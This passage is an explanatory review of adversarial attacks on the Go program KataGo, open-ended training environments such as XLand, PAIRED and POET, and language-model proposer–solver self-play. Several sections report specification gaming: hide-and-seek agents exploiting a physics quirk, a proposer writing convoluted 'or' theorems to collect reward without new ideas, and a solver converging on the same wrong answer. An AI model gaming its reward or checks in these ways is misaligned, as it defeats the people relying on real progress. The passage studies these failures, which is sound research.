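| Transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained adversary in the table almost stopped working once the program searched more, which was not true of the original attack on the undefended KataGo. But although every defended program could beat the attacks it had trained on, each lost to variants that a person would find no harder to answer. Using search in place of understanding the position took a lot of computation, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that in some games KataGo failed to find the correct move even after a billion visits.

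Later networks resist the known attack better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a 2025 network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, it cut the attack's estimated success from 70 to 24 percent. However, those games came from an adversary trained against a different program, and Tseng and colleagues had found that resistance to an old adversary is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

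KataGo has kept improving. Volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games by 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has misread complicated fights less often since it adopted transformers. Neither fact shows whether a newly trained adversary would still beat it. KataGo's published ratings come only from games between its own networks, and such games had failed to reveal the weakness before.

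### Why self-play missed it

A self-play program learns about the positions that its own games reach. If a particular blunder comes up in one self-play game in 100,000, correcting it can raise the program's win rate in self-play by at most 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But an adversary that can steer every game into that position wins every game. Strength in self-play therefore puts no useful limit on exploitability, because it is averaged over the program's own games, and an opponent can steer play into positions that those games rarely reach.

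KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a similar account in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study. He said rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn their many variations, such as differences in size, in what is inside them and in how many empty points each group touches. In *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that the network had learned a simple method of passing counts of those empty points from stone to stone. This method would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, which leaves little pressure to learn a better one. On a ring, though, a count can travel all the way round and be added again.

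Wu also thought that convolutional networks were part of the problem, but the transformer's failure counts against that. Since both are neural networks trained by self-play, the failure doesn't prove that self-play is to blame. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation either. In the nine-round defence, 18 percent of the program's games were against a ring-making adversary, and it still didn't learn a rule that covered the next variant. Human beginners grasp the idea after a brief explanation.

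### Whether exploiters would have found it

KataGo may have been vulnerable because it trained without exploiters. Main exploiters do roughly what Wang and colleagues' adversary did, but during training instead of afterwards, and both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods as a possible remedy. AlphaStar's ablations support the idea, since adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the population harder to beat. But nobody in those experiments trained a new attacker against the finished main agents, so they don't test whether league training prevents the kind of attack that beat KataGo.

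The nine-round defence is a partial test of league training, since it was in effect a small league with one main agent and one exploiter, and games against earlier adversaries stayed in the training data. It failed to produce a robust program. The way the adversaries were trained may partly explain this, because each continued from the previous one, without the resets that AlphaStar used to get more varied attacks. Tseng and colleagues twice started an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to make rings. One discovered the gift attack, which was new. The other rediscovered rings and still beat the program, which had trained for nine rounds to stop them.

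*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a fighting game. It compares agents from several two-player training methods, including a league and PSRO, with an agent trained in single-player mode. Almost all the two-player agents were harder to exploit than the single-player agent. But an attacker trained with PPO eventually won more than half its games against every two-player agent, and people could beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks. These agents were much weaker players than AlphaStar, and a longer-running league might have done better. Still, the result shows that exploiters can miss even simple weaknesses.

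The main obstacle may be computation. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A league can therefore cover more weaknesses if it finds attacks with less computation, for example by not training a new opponent for each one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game situations in which an existing agent plays badly and keeps a varied collection of the worst. Like KataGo's ring positions, these situations change where the game starts but not the opponent.

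## Generating new games and worlds as well as new opponents

If a single game runs out of useful challenges, researchers can also vary the map, the rules and the players' goals, so that the curriculum includes new games as well as new opponents.

Leibo and colleagues called the difficulty of producing all these games the "problem problem". An agent becomes only as capable as its environments require, and people build new environments slowly, much as they design video games. They argued that nature doesn't have this bottleneck because each species is part of the environment of the others. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released the oxygen that many later species came to depend on. Leibo and colleagues used "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another in this way.

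They distinguished exogenous challenges, which come from rivals, from endogenous challenges, which arise inside a group when its members compete or fail to coordinate. A game between two single agents poses only exogenous challenges, while a team game can pose both. In both kinds of game, agents can only use what their world contains.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports an OpenAI experiment that shows how far an autocurriculum can go in one simple game. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game,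 which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages.

| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
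| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The team had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge. Agents could ride a box only because of a quirk in the simulation. They could push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

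Each new strategy gave the other team something different to learn, so this is good evidence that competition can produce a varied curriculum without a designer. But six strategies is a short list for hundreds of millions of games. All but running and chasing depend on a box or a ramp, and the seekers have no tools left once the hiders have locked everything. (Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do so.)

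In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, fewer stages appeared when the team reduced the random variation between arenas. On separate tests of skills such as navigation and construction, agents trained on hide-and-seek sometimes learned faster or finished with higher scores than agents starting from scratch, but the team described the differences as "not drastic".

### How XLand builds a task

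Two years later, DeepMind built XLand, a system that varied the goals as well as the arena. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an XLand task as having three parts.

- **A world** is a landscape of floors and ramps, built from tiles, with objects and players at fixed starting positions. Objects come in four shapes and three colours. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.
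- **A game** gives each player a goal. Goals combine simple statements about what is near, on, holding or seeing what, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent".
- **Co-players** are the agents that control the other players. There are up to two of them, and they have goals of their own.

A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and a player earns a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is satisfied. The agent sees the world through a simulated camera and receives its own goal as input, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

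Hide-and-seek in XLand needs just one statement per player, "see the opponent" for the seeker and its negation for the hider. The same vocabulary can express rock-paper-scissors, with three coloured spheres in place of the three throws. Players can also have identical goals, which makes the game fully cooperative, so most XLand games are not zero-sum, unlike those in the earlier sections.

The number of combinations is enormous. A landscape of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts. With about 200 simple statements, and goals made of three options with three statements each, the formulas that Stooke and colleagues derive put the number of distinct two-player games between about 2 × 10^34 and 5 × 10^36. (Their text says more than 10^37, which is above their own upper limit.)

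### Choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

Most random tasks would teach an agent little, because it either succeeds already or never scores. XLand therefore filters them. The agent and a player that moves at random each try a proposed task ten times, and the agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score: Pr[R > a] < b.
2. The agent usually beats the random player by some margin: Pr[R > R_random + c] > d.
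3. The random player's average score is low: V_random < e.

Here R is the score in one attempt, V is an average score, and a to e are adjustable thresholds. Stooke and colleagues give the example values a = 450, b = 0.1, c = 2, d = 0.9 and e = 5. With ten attempts, these values require the agent to score at most 450 and beat the random player by more than 2 in every attempt. The table applies these values to four invented tasks.

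| Task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand near a visible object | 600 to 800 | 3 | Reject: already solved |
| Carry a cube up three floors | 0 nine times, 12 once | 0 | Reject: too hard |
| Stay out of sight of a motionless player | 300 to 400 | 250 | Reject: luck is enough |
| Bring a cube across the map | 30 to 200 | 1 | Accept |

The agent therefore never trains on a task it always fails. It can reach such tasks only by getting better at similar, easier ones. This is why the team wanted small changes to a world or goal to cause small changes in difficulty, and checked that XLand had this property.

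Thresholds that suit a beginner may not suit an expert, so the team trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. They periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, as in DeepMind's Capture the Flag system. Over time, the accepted tasks came to involve stronger co-players, more competition and fewer alternative ways to score, although the team had not designed the filter to favour these features.

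### A score for agents that play millions of games

An average score across XLand would mislead, because some games allow far more points than others and because success on easy games can hide complete failure elsewhere. Stooke and colleagues first divided an agent's score on each game by the score that the best mixture of known agents, a Nash equilibrium, could guarantee. This benchmark score rises as better agents appear. They then sorted the results from worst to best and recorded every percentile from 0 to 50.

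One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every one of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more. Three invented agents show how this differs from ranking by average:

| Agent | Average | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scores 90 on 60 percent of games, 0 on the rest | 54 | 0 | 90 |
| B: scores 40 on every game | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C: scores 100 on 45 percent of games, 0 on the rest | 45 | 0 | 0 |

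B is better than C despite its lower average, because C fails on most games. A and B cannot be ranked, since each does better at some percentiles.

### Five generations of agents

Training ran in five generations. Each new population began by learning to imitate the previous population's best agent, which also joined the pool of co-players. At the start, this pool held only a player that did nothing and one that moved at random.

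In the first two generations, an agent earned a reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. The team called this self reward-play because the agent in effect plays both sides of a contest. It encouraged agents to explore, whereas the ordinary reward discourages an agent from changing a situation that might already be earning points. Later generations used the ordinary reward.

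| | Games with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

These results come from 11,746 test tasks not used in training. The median can exceed 100 percent because scores were measured against a fixed set of older agents. The gain at the 10th percentile is more informative than the small rise in the first column, where a game counts as a success even if the agent satisfied its goal for one step out of 900.

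The filter seems to have mattered more than any other part. Removing only the filter lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65 percent. In the early generations, an agent with neither the filter nor self reward-play learned nothing useful. Training in generations also helped, since generation 5 did better than generation 4 even when the team kept generation 4 running for just as long.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, making 3.4 million tasks. That took 200 billion steps, or roughly 850 years of play at normal speed. Even so, the agents played only a tiny fraction of the possible games, so their success on the test tasks must come from what the games have in common.

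### What the XLand agents could and couldn't do

The final agent scored at least once on every test task except those the team judged impossible even for a person, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up. It averaged 585 out of a theoretical maximum of 900 on 42 games designed by people, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag.

Some of the agent's solutions looked inventive. In one game, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor without a ramp, although its training worlds had always had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviour often looked accidental, though it occurred consistently. Shuffling objects until it recognises success is a useful general method for an agent to learn, but it works best when lucky arrangements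 are not too rare.

The failures are at least as informative:

- When a chasm separated the agent from its target, the agent fell in and could not get out. No training world contained a place with no escape.
- The agent could build one ramp, but failed on tasks that required several.
- In another task, the agent had to lead a co-player that was following it onto a particular floor. The agent never experimented with the co-player's behaviour, and never scored.
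- In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The agent learned to steal that sphere, but did not deliberately pick up the purple one, which would have countered it.

Further training could close some of these gaps. On a selection of the hand-designed games, the agent averaged 39 percent of the maximum score without practice and 77 percent after 30 minutes of practice on each game. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes scored about 9 percent. The games the first agent learned included an easier version of the one about leading a co-player.

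XLand also offered a test of whether varied games prevent forgetting. Stooke and colleagues had 13 versions of the final agent, from different points in training, play hide-and-seek against one another. Later versions were generally better in both roles, although they had never trained on hide-and-seek or against one another. This is encouraging, but a strong opponent might still be able to exploit the final agent, because nobody trained one to try.

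### Learning a new game in a few attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced an agent called AdA and a new version of XLand. This version added rules that transform objects, and some of these rules are hidden from the player. For example, a yellow sphere might turn into a purple pyramid when it touches a black cube. If the rule is hidden, a player who needs the pyramid has to discover it by experiment.

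AdA gets several trials at the same task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent remembers what happened, and training rewards it for using that memory. The agent isn't trained further during testing, so any improvement between trials comes from its memory.

On 30 hand-designed tasks outside AdA's training set, both AdA and human players improved with more trials. AdA improved at least as quickly as people, especially over the first few trials, and benefited from extra trials on more than 80 percent of the tasks. Its ability to learn during a test was an advance over XLand's first agents, which had mostly been tested on what they could do immediately. But AdA had practised on a vast number of tasks built from the same kinds of objects and rules, and the human players had not, so the comparison does not show that AdA would learn an unfamiliar kind of game as quickly as a person.

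### Choosing environments by regret

XLand's filter compares the agent with a worse player, while PAIRED, a competing method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares it with a player that might be better. PAIRED trains three networks. A designer builds environments, such as mazes, and two agents attempt them: the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and the antagonist.

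For an environment θ, let U(π, θ) be the average score of an agent π. The protagonist's regret is estimated as

regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ).

The designer and the antagonist both try to increase this number, and the protagonist tries to reduce it. The method is therefore a zero-sum game between the protagonist and the other two. With success rates as scores, three mazes might look like this:

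| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Long detour | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would choose the maze with the sealed goal, from which the protagonist learns nothing. A designer that maximises regret chooses the maze with the long detour, since the antagonist's success proves that this maze is solvable. As the protagonist improves on it, regret falls and the designer has to find a different maze.

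True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent. If the three networks reach an equilibrium, the protagonist minimises its maximum regret over all the environments the designer can build. In practice, the antagonist is also still learning. A hard maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of zero, just like an impossible one, so the designer gets no reward for proposing it.

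Later methods dropped the trained designer. Prioritised Level Replay, by Minqi Jiang and colleagues, samples environments at random and returns to those where the agent's predictions of its own reward were least accurate. ACCEL, by Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues, makes small edits to these environments, so difficulty can increase gradually. Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found in 2024 that the usual substitutes for regret mostly tracked how often the agent succeeded. They got better results by choosing environments with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. AlphaStar's league used the same quantity to choose evenly matched opponents.

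Learning can stop even when regret is measured perfectly. Suppose two mazes look identical at the start, but the goal is behind the left door in the first and the right door in the second. Opening the wrong door ends the game. An agent that knew which maze it was in would always succeed, but a real agent has to guess. If it chooses left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first maze and p in the second. The best it can do is choose each door half the time, for a regret of 0.5 in both.

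Training cannot lower that figure, but the designer will keep proposing these two mazes as long as every other maze has a regret below 0.5. It would never propose a third maze with a regret of 0.3, even if the agent could eliminate all of that regret with practice. Michael Beukman and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and proposed fixing the agent's behaviour in environments where its regret cannot fall, then repeating the process with the rest. Nash response has a similar problem in the disc game, where training stops at an equilibrium even though the agents could still learn to win by more.

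### Growing environments and agents in pairs

XLand and PAIRED both aim to train one agent for many environments. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, instead gives each environment its own agent. Its environments were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground.

1. Start with flat ground and one untrained walker.
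2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Make altered copies of courses on which the walkers do well. Discard any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and give preference to those least like earlier courses.
4. Regularly test walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The swaps help because practice on one course can solve a problem on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on a bent knee, which worked well enough that training didn't correct it. A copy was moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand upright to get over them. When its upright descendant was moved back to flat ground, it was faster than the original.

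Training directly on the hardest courses failed, as did a simple curriculum that moved step by step towards them. The route to a difficult course can therefore pass through courses nobody would have chosen as preparation. A regret-based designer could in principle find the same route, but POET explores many routes at once, which requires training a separate agent on each.

### Learned worlds

XLand's programmers had to specify every object and physical rule. A world model instead learns to simulate an environment from recordings, by predicting what the screen will show after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a person or an agent move around in it. The abstract of the NeurIPS keynote *Genie 3* describes this as a way to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

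However, a curriculum needs tasks, a way to judge success and a rule for what to practise next, as well as a supply of worlds. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie 3 receives no information about the agent's goal and only simulates the results of the agent's actions. It can run for several minutes, but its memory goes back only about one minute, so an agent that hides an object and returns two minutes later may not find it.

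*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, a version of the company's Gemini language model, that watches a screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. To improve further in an unfamiliar game, it used two more copies of Gemini. One proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current situation, and the other watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, without new human demonstrations.

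The evidence for the agent's abilities varies in strength:

- **Games outside the training set.** In Minecraft, where the game's internal state decides success, the agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, it beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points.
- **Practice in an unfamiliar game.** On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the agent's scores rose with each round of practice until all the tasks passed the threshold of 50. On some tasks, it outscored recordings of human players.
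- **Worlds generated by Genie 3.** The agent could find its way to named landmarks in realistic streets and landscapes. The team demonstrated this with examples and gave no success rate. It also reported that the agent could improve through practice in these worlds.

The Minecraft result is the most reliable, but it measures what the agent could do before any practice of its own. The ASKA practice scores came from the same kind of judge that supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could come from the agent learning what the judge scores highly. The team had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

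Outside researchers found the results interesting. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, said in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". He added that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. However, much of SIMA 2's skill comes from people. Two standard Gemini models without training on gameplay completed only 3 and 7 percent of tasks in the games SIMA 2 had trained on.

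*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a learned model of Minecraft instead of in the game itself. This model simulates an existing game, so it does not by itself add new games to the curriculum.

In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced Genie 4, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement (*Genie 4*, 2026). *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, although longer sessions can still produce visual errors. A Gemini model can now watch the scene and steer it through a sequence of events, which could help to set up tasks. These improvements to the simulator are only indirect evidence that agents will learn more from it.

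Errors in a simulator matter more for training than for entertainment. The hide-and-seek agents exploited a flaw in a hand-written physics engine. An agent rewarded inside a learned world could likewise discover tricks that work only because the model predicts incorrectly, and these would be useless anywhere else.

### The limits of the generator

Choosing a game at random and then playing it can be described as one larger game whose first move is the random choice. A generator that can produce only finitely many finite games is therefore still subject to the bound on a fixed game, although that bound may be far too large to matter in practice.

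The more serious limit is the range of games the generator can express. All of XLand's games concern whether players and a few kinds of objects are near, on, holding or seeing one another. More combinations of these relations would never require an agent to read a sign, keep a promise or climb out of a chasm. DeepMind described the process as potentially open-ended, limited only by what XLand could express and what the agent's network could learn.

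POET provides some direct evidence of this limit. In a 2020 experiment, the total number of new courses that the system had both invented and eventually solved levelled off with the original set of obstacles. With a more flexible way of describing the terrain, the total was still rising when the experiment ended, but even this version could only produce ground for a walker to cross.

A world model trained on video offers a much wider range of worlds, since a person can ask for almost any scene in words. Its limits are harder to state, and depend on what its training videos contained, how long it can keep a world consistent and whether a judge can recognise success. Tasks written as computer programs have no comparable limit, because a program can specify any task that a computer can run and check. Someone or something still has to write programs that specify tasks worth solving, and researchers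 increasingly use language models for this.

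## Language models that set problems for themselves

In proposer–solver training, one copy of a language model (the proposer) sets problems, another (the solver) attempts them, and both learn from the results. If the problems get harder as the solver improves, the curriculum could in principle continue forever. So far, this training has tended to stall, sometimes within a few rounds.

### One round of training

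Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a typical version for mathematics. Both roles start as copies of the same model.

1. The proposer writes a problem.
2. The solver attempts it ten times.
3. A checker marks the attempts. R-Zero has no outside checker, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The pass rate p is the share of attempts that give this answer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the proposer to write more problems with a pass rate near one half. The solver stays fixed during this stage.
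5. The updated proposer writes 8,000 problems. A filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten attempts agree with the majority.
6. The solver trains on these problems, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for any other. The next round starts with the improved solver.

The proposer's reward in step 4 is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the same batch. At a pass rate of 0, the formula gives 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. At 0.5 it gives 1, and at 1 it gives 0 again. (With a majority vote, p can't actually reach 0, because the most common answer always has at least one vote. With an outside checker, every attempt can fail.)

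The solver learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. Many of these systems train with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, none is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. For pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and it is largest when p is one half.

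Some systems favour harder problems. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, train a model to prove theorems. They keep a proposed theorem as an example for the proposer only if the solver proves it in at most a quarter of its attempts. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, use a difficulty reward of 1 − p, but give no reward for a problem that the solver never solves or that is among the easiest 30 percent of its batch. The table assumes that only the problem with a pass rate of 1 falls in that easiest group.

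| Pass rate | R-Zero | Self-guided self-play | STP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Discard |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.875 | Keep |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | Discard |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Discard |

### Unequal and partly cooperative roles

The proposer and the solver have different jobs, so their game is not symmetric, and it is not zero-sum either. Under R-Zero's reward, if the pass rate on a hard problem rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the solver does better and the proposer's reward doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If the pass rate on an easier problem rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the solver again does better but the proposer's reward halves. The two roles therefore share an interest in hard problems becoming solvable, and conflict over easy ones. (SPIRAL, which trains language models on ordinary zero-sum games, keeps the older arrangement.)

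Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) show in *Search Self-play* why a purely competitive version fails. They train a model to answer questions with a search engine, and reward the proposer whenever the solver is wrong. With this reward alone, the proposer could win every time by writing questions whose stated answers are false. To prevent this, the team first gives the solver the documents that the proposer found while writing the question. Only questions that the solver answers correctly with those documents enter the competition, where it has to find the information itself.

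Without a test that rules out impossible questions, setting them forever would be an equilibrium of the competitive game between setter and solver, so the convergence proofs for double oracle and its descendants are of little help. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) instead treats the setter and solver as cooperating agents in its analysis of how self-play can keep improving.

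### What checks the answers

The main systems differ most in how they decide whether an answer is right.

- STP and self-guided self-play use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.
- In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes short Python programs and sets three kinds of problem about them: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running the code settles the answer.
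- R-Zero uses majority votes. Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, do so too, but also reward the proposer for variety.
- *SPICE* (2025) describes a proposer that draws its problems from a large collection of documents. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, extend this approach to tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a summary, and have a frozen copy of the original model grade the results.
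- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have the proposer write a complete program that both runs the task and scores it.

Other projects use checkers for narrower subjects. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search engine, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses software that solves optimisation problems.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concluded that systems improve more when their checkers are more reliable. It ranked formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work as the least. Individual comparisons don't always fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9 percent, while Absolute Zero, which has a more reliable checker, reached 46.4. But R-Zero practised mathematics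 and Absolute Zero practised programming, so this is weak evidence about the checkers.

With a reliable checker, STP can train a model on theorems that the model proposes for itself. The usual alternative is expert iteration, in which a model attempts a fixed list of theorems and trains on its own successful proofs. This works until the remaining theorems are too hard. At one point in Dong and Ma's experiments, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved theorems were correct, which left almost nothing to learn from. By contrast, the solver could prove at least 47 percent of the theorems that the model had proposed for itself.

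The proposer starts from a theorem with a known proof and writes a related one. For example, it started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, and produced the harder statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The main run began with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already trained on proofs, and lasted 48 rounds, with 3.6 million proposed theorems and 241 million attempted proofs. On miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school mathematics, the share of theorems proved within 3,200 attempts rose from 53.3 to 65.0 percent. The model also proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, the list of about 89,000 statements used in training. The previous best was 13.2 percent, from expert iteration.

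That second figure understates the achievement. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were impossible to prove, mostly because of missing assumptions. They estimate that a perfect prover could prove only 39 to 69 percent of the list.

R-Zero's gains came from a much shorter run of three rounds, each with 15 solver training steps. (The paper's abstract reports a 6.49-point gain in mathematics for the 4-billion-parameter model, somewhat less than the main table implies.) To test whether training the proposer mattered, Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on problems from a proposer that never learned. This produced a third of the full gain on the 4-billion-parameter model and about two-thirds on an 8-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 48.6 to 52.1, compared with 53.7 for the full method. Much of the larger model's benefit therefore came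 from practising on self-written problems, whether or not they adapted to the solver.

### Wrong majority answers

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the solver answers 12 in six of its ten attempts and 15 in the other four. R-Zero treats the majority answer, 12, as correct, so it records a pass rate of 0.6, gives the proposer a reward of 0.8 and keeps the problem. Training then rewards the solver for answering 12. With an outside checker, the pass rate would have been 0.4 and the proposer's reward still 0.8, but training would have rewarded the solver for answering 15.

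The proposer's reward makes such cases more common because it favours problems on which the solver's answers differ from one attempt to the next. Huang and colleagues measured this by treating the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. The majority answer was right on 79 percent of the problems from the first round, 69 percent from the second and 63 percent from the third. The problems also got harder, as the solver from the first round scored 59 percent on that round's problems and 47 percent on the third round's.

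Performance then fell at every model size tested. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 after the third round and dropped to 46.5 after the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, while larger models took longer to start declining.

Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. In a second check, with a Gemini model judging the answers, the smallest model began to decline when 71 percent of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49 percent were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on a model's own output also reduces its variety and amplifies its existing biases.

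They tested three parts of the design that might protect against these problems. The first two comparisons, both on the 4-billion-parameter model, gave these averages:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Zero | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without the filter on pass rates | 47.4 | 26.7 |
| Without the penalty for similar problems | 45.8 | 28.7 |

In the third comparison, both roles shared one set of weights. This version peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 43.9 after four, by which time only a third of its majority answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it has written itself. The version with separate weights also declined, but later.

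*Survive or Collapse* also found that filtering the problems that enter the training set affects stability more than fine-tuning the reward does. More surprisingly, it found that giving the proposer access to true answers can speed up a collapse if the solver is still rewarded for agreeing with itself. The solver can reach perfect agreement by giving the same wrong answer every time. It learns to do this sooner when the problems are clean and well-formed, so true answers help only if the solver's reward also uses them.

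### Repetition of familiar ideas

R-Zero penalizes similar problems, but it compares only their wording and only within one batch. The penalty therefore misses problems that need the same method but share few words, as well as ideas that the proposer repeats from earlier batches. Kwan and colleagues argue that this is why earlier systems do little for models already trained on large amounts of human-written material.

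OpenSIR compares each new problem with all the earlier ones. A separate network turns every problem into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that problems with similar meanings get similar lists. The proposer gets a higher reward for a problem whose embedding is far from those of all earlier problems, and also for moderate pass rates and for problems that need long solutions. The collection starts with a single problem, "What is 1+1?"

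The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for two versions of Meta's Llama that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Further training | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| R-Zero | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| 7,473 human-written problems | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| OpenSIR | 29.6 | 33.1 |

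OpenSIR added 3.7 and 2.4 points on two models that had already been trained extensively on reasoning, while the two older methods lowered the score in three of four cases. The diversity reward nearly doubled the number of mathematical concepts that the problems covered, which is direct evidence that it reduces repetition. The comparison with R-Zero is less direct evidence because the systems differ in other ways. For example, OpenSIR uses a single set of weights for both roles, which had made R-Zero worse. OpenSIR also needed the reward for moderate pass rates to limit difficulty. Without it, the proposer drifted towards harder problems that were increasingly invalid.

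### Complicated problems that teach little

A problem can have the right pass rate and still be useless, even with a perfect checker and a wide range of topics. Bailey and colleagues studied this in a 200-round loop on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored these new theorems for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

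When the team removed the Guide, the proposer eventually began to write long statements joining many claims with "or". More than 80 percent of its theorems took this form, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the originals, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. These statements are presumably awkward enough to keep the pass rate in the rewarded range without requiring any new mathematical idea. The solver could prove more of the proposed theorems than before, but this extra practice didn't help it with the original set.

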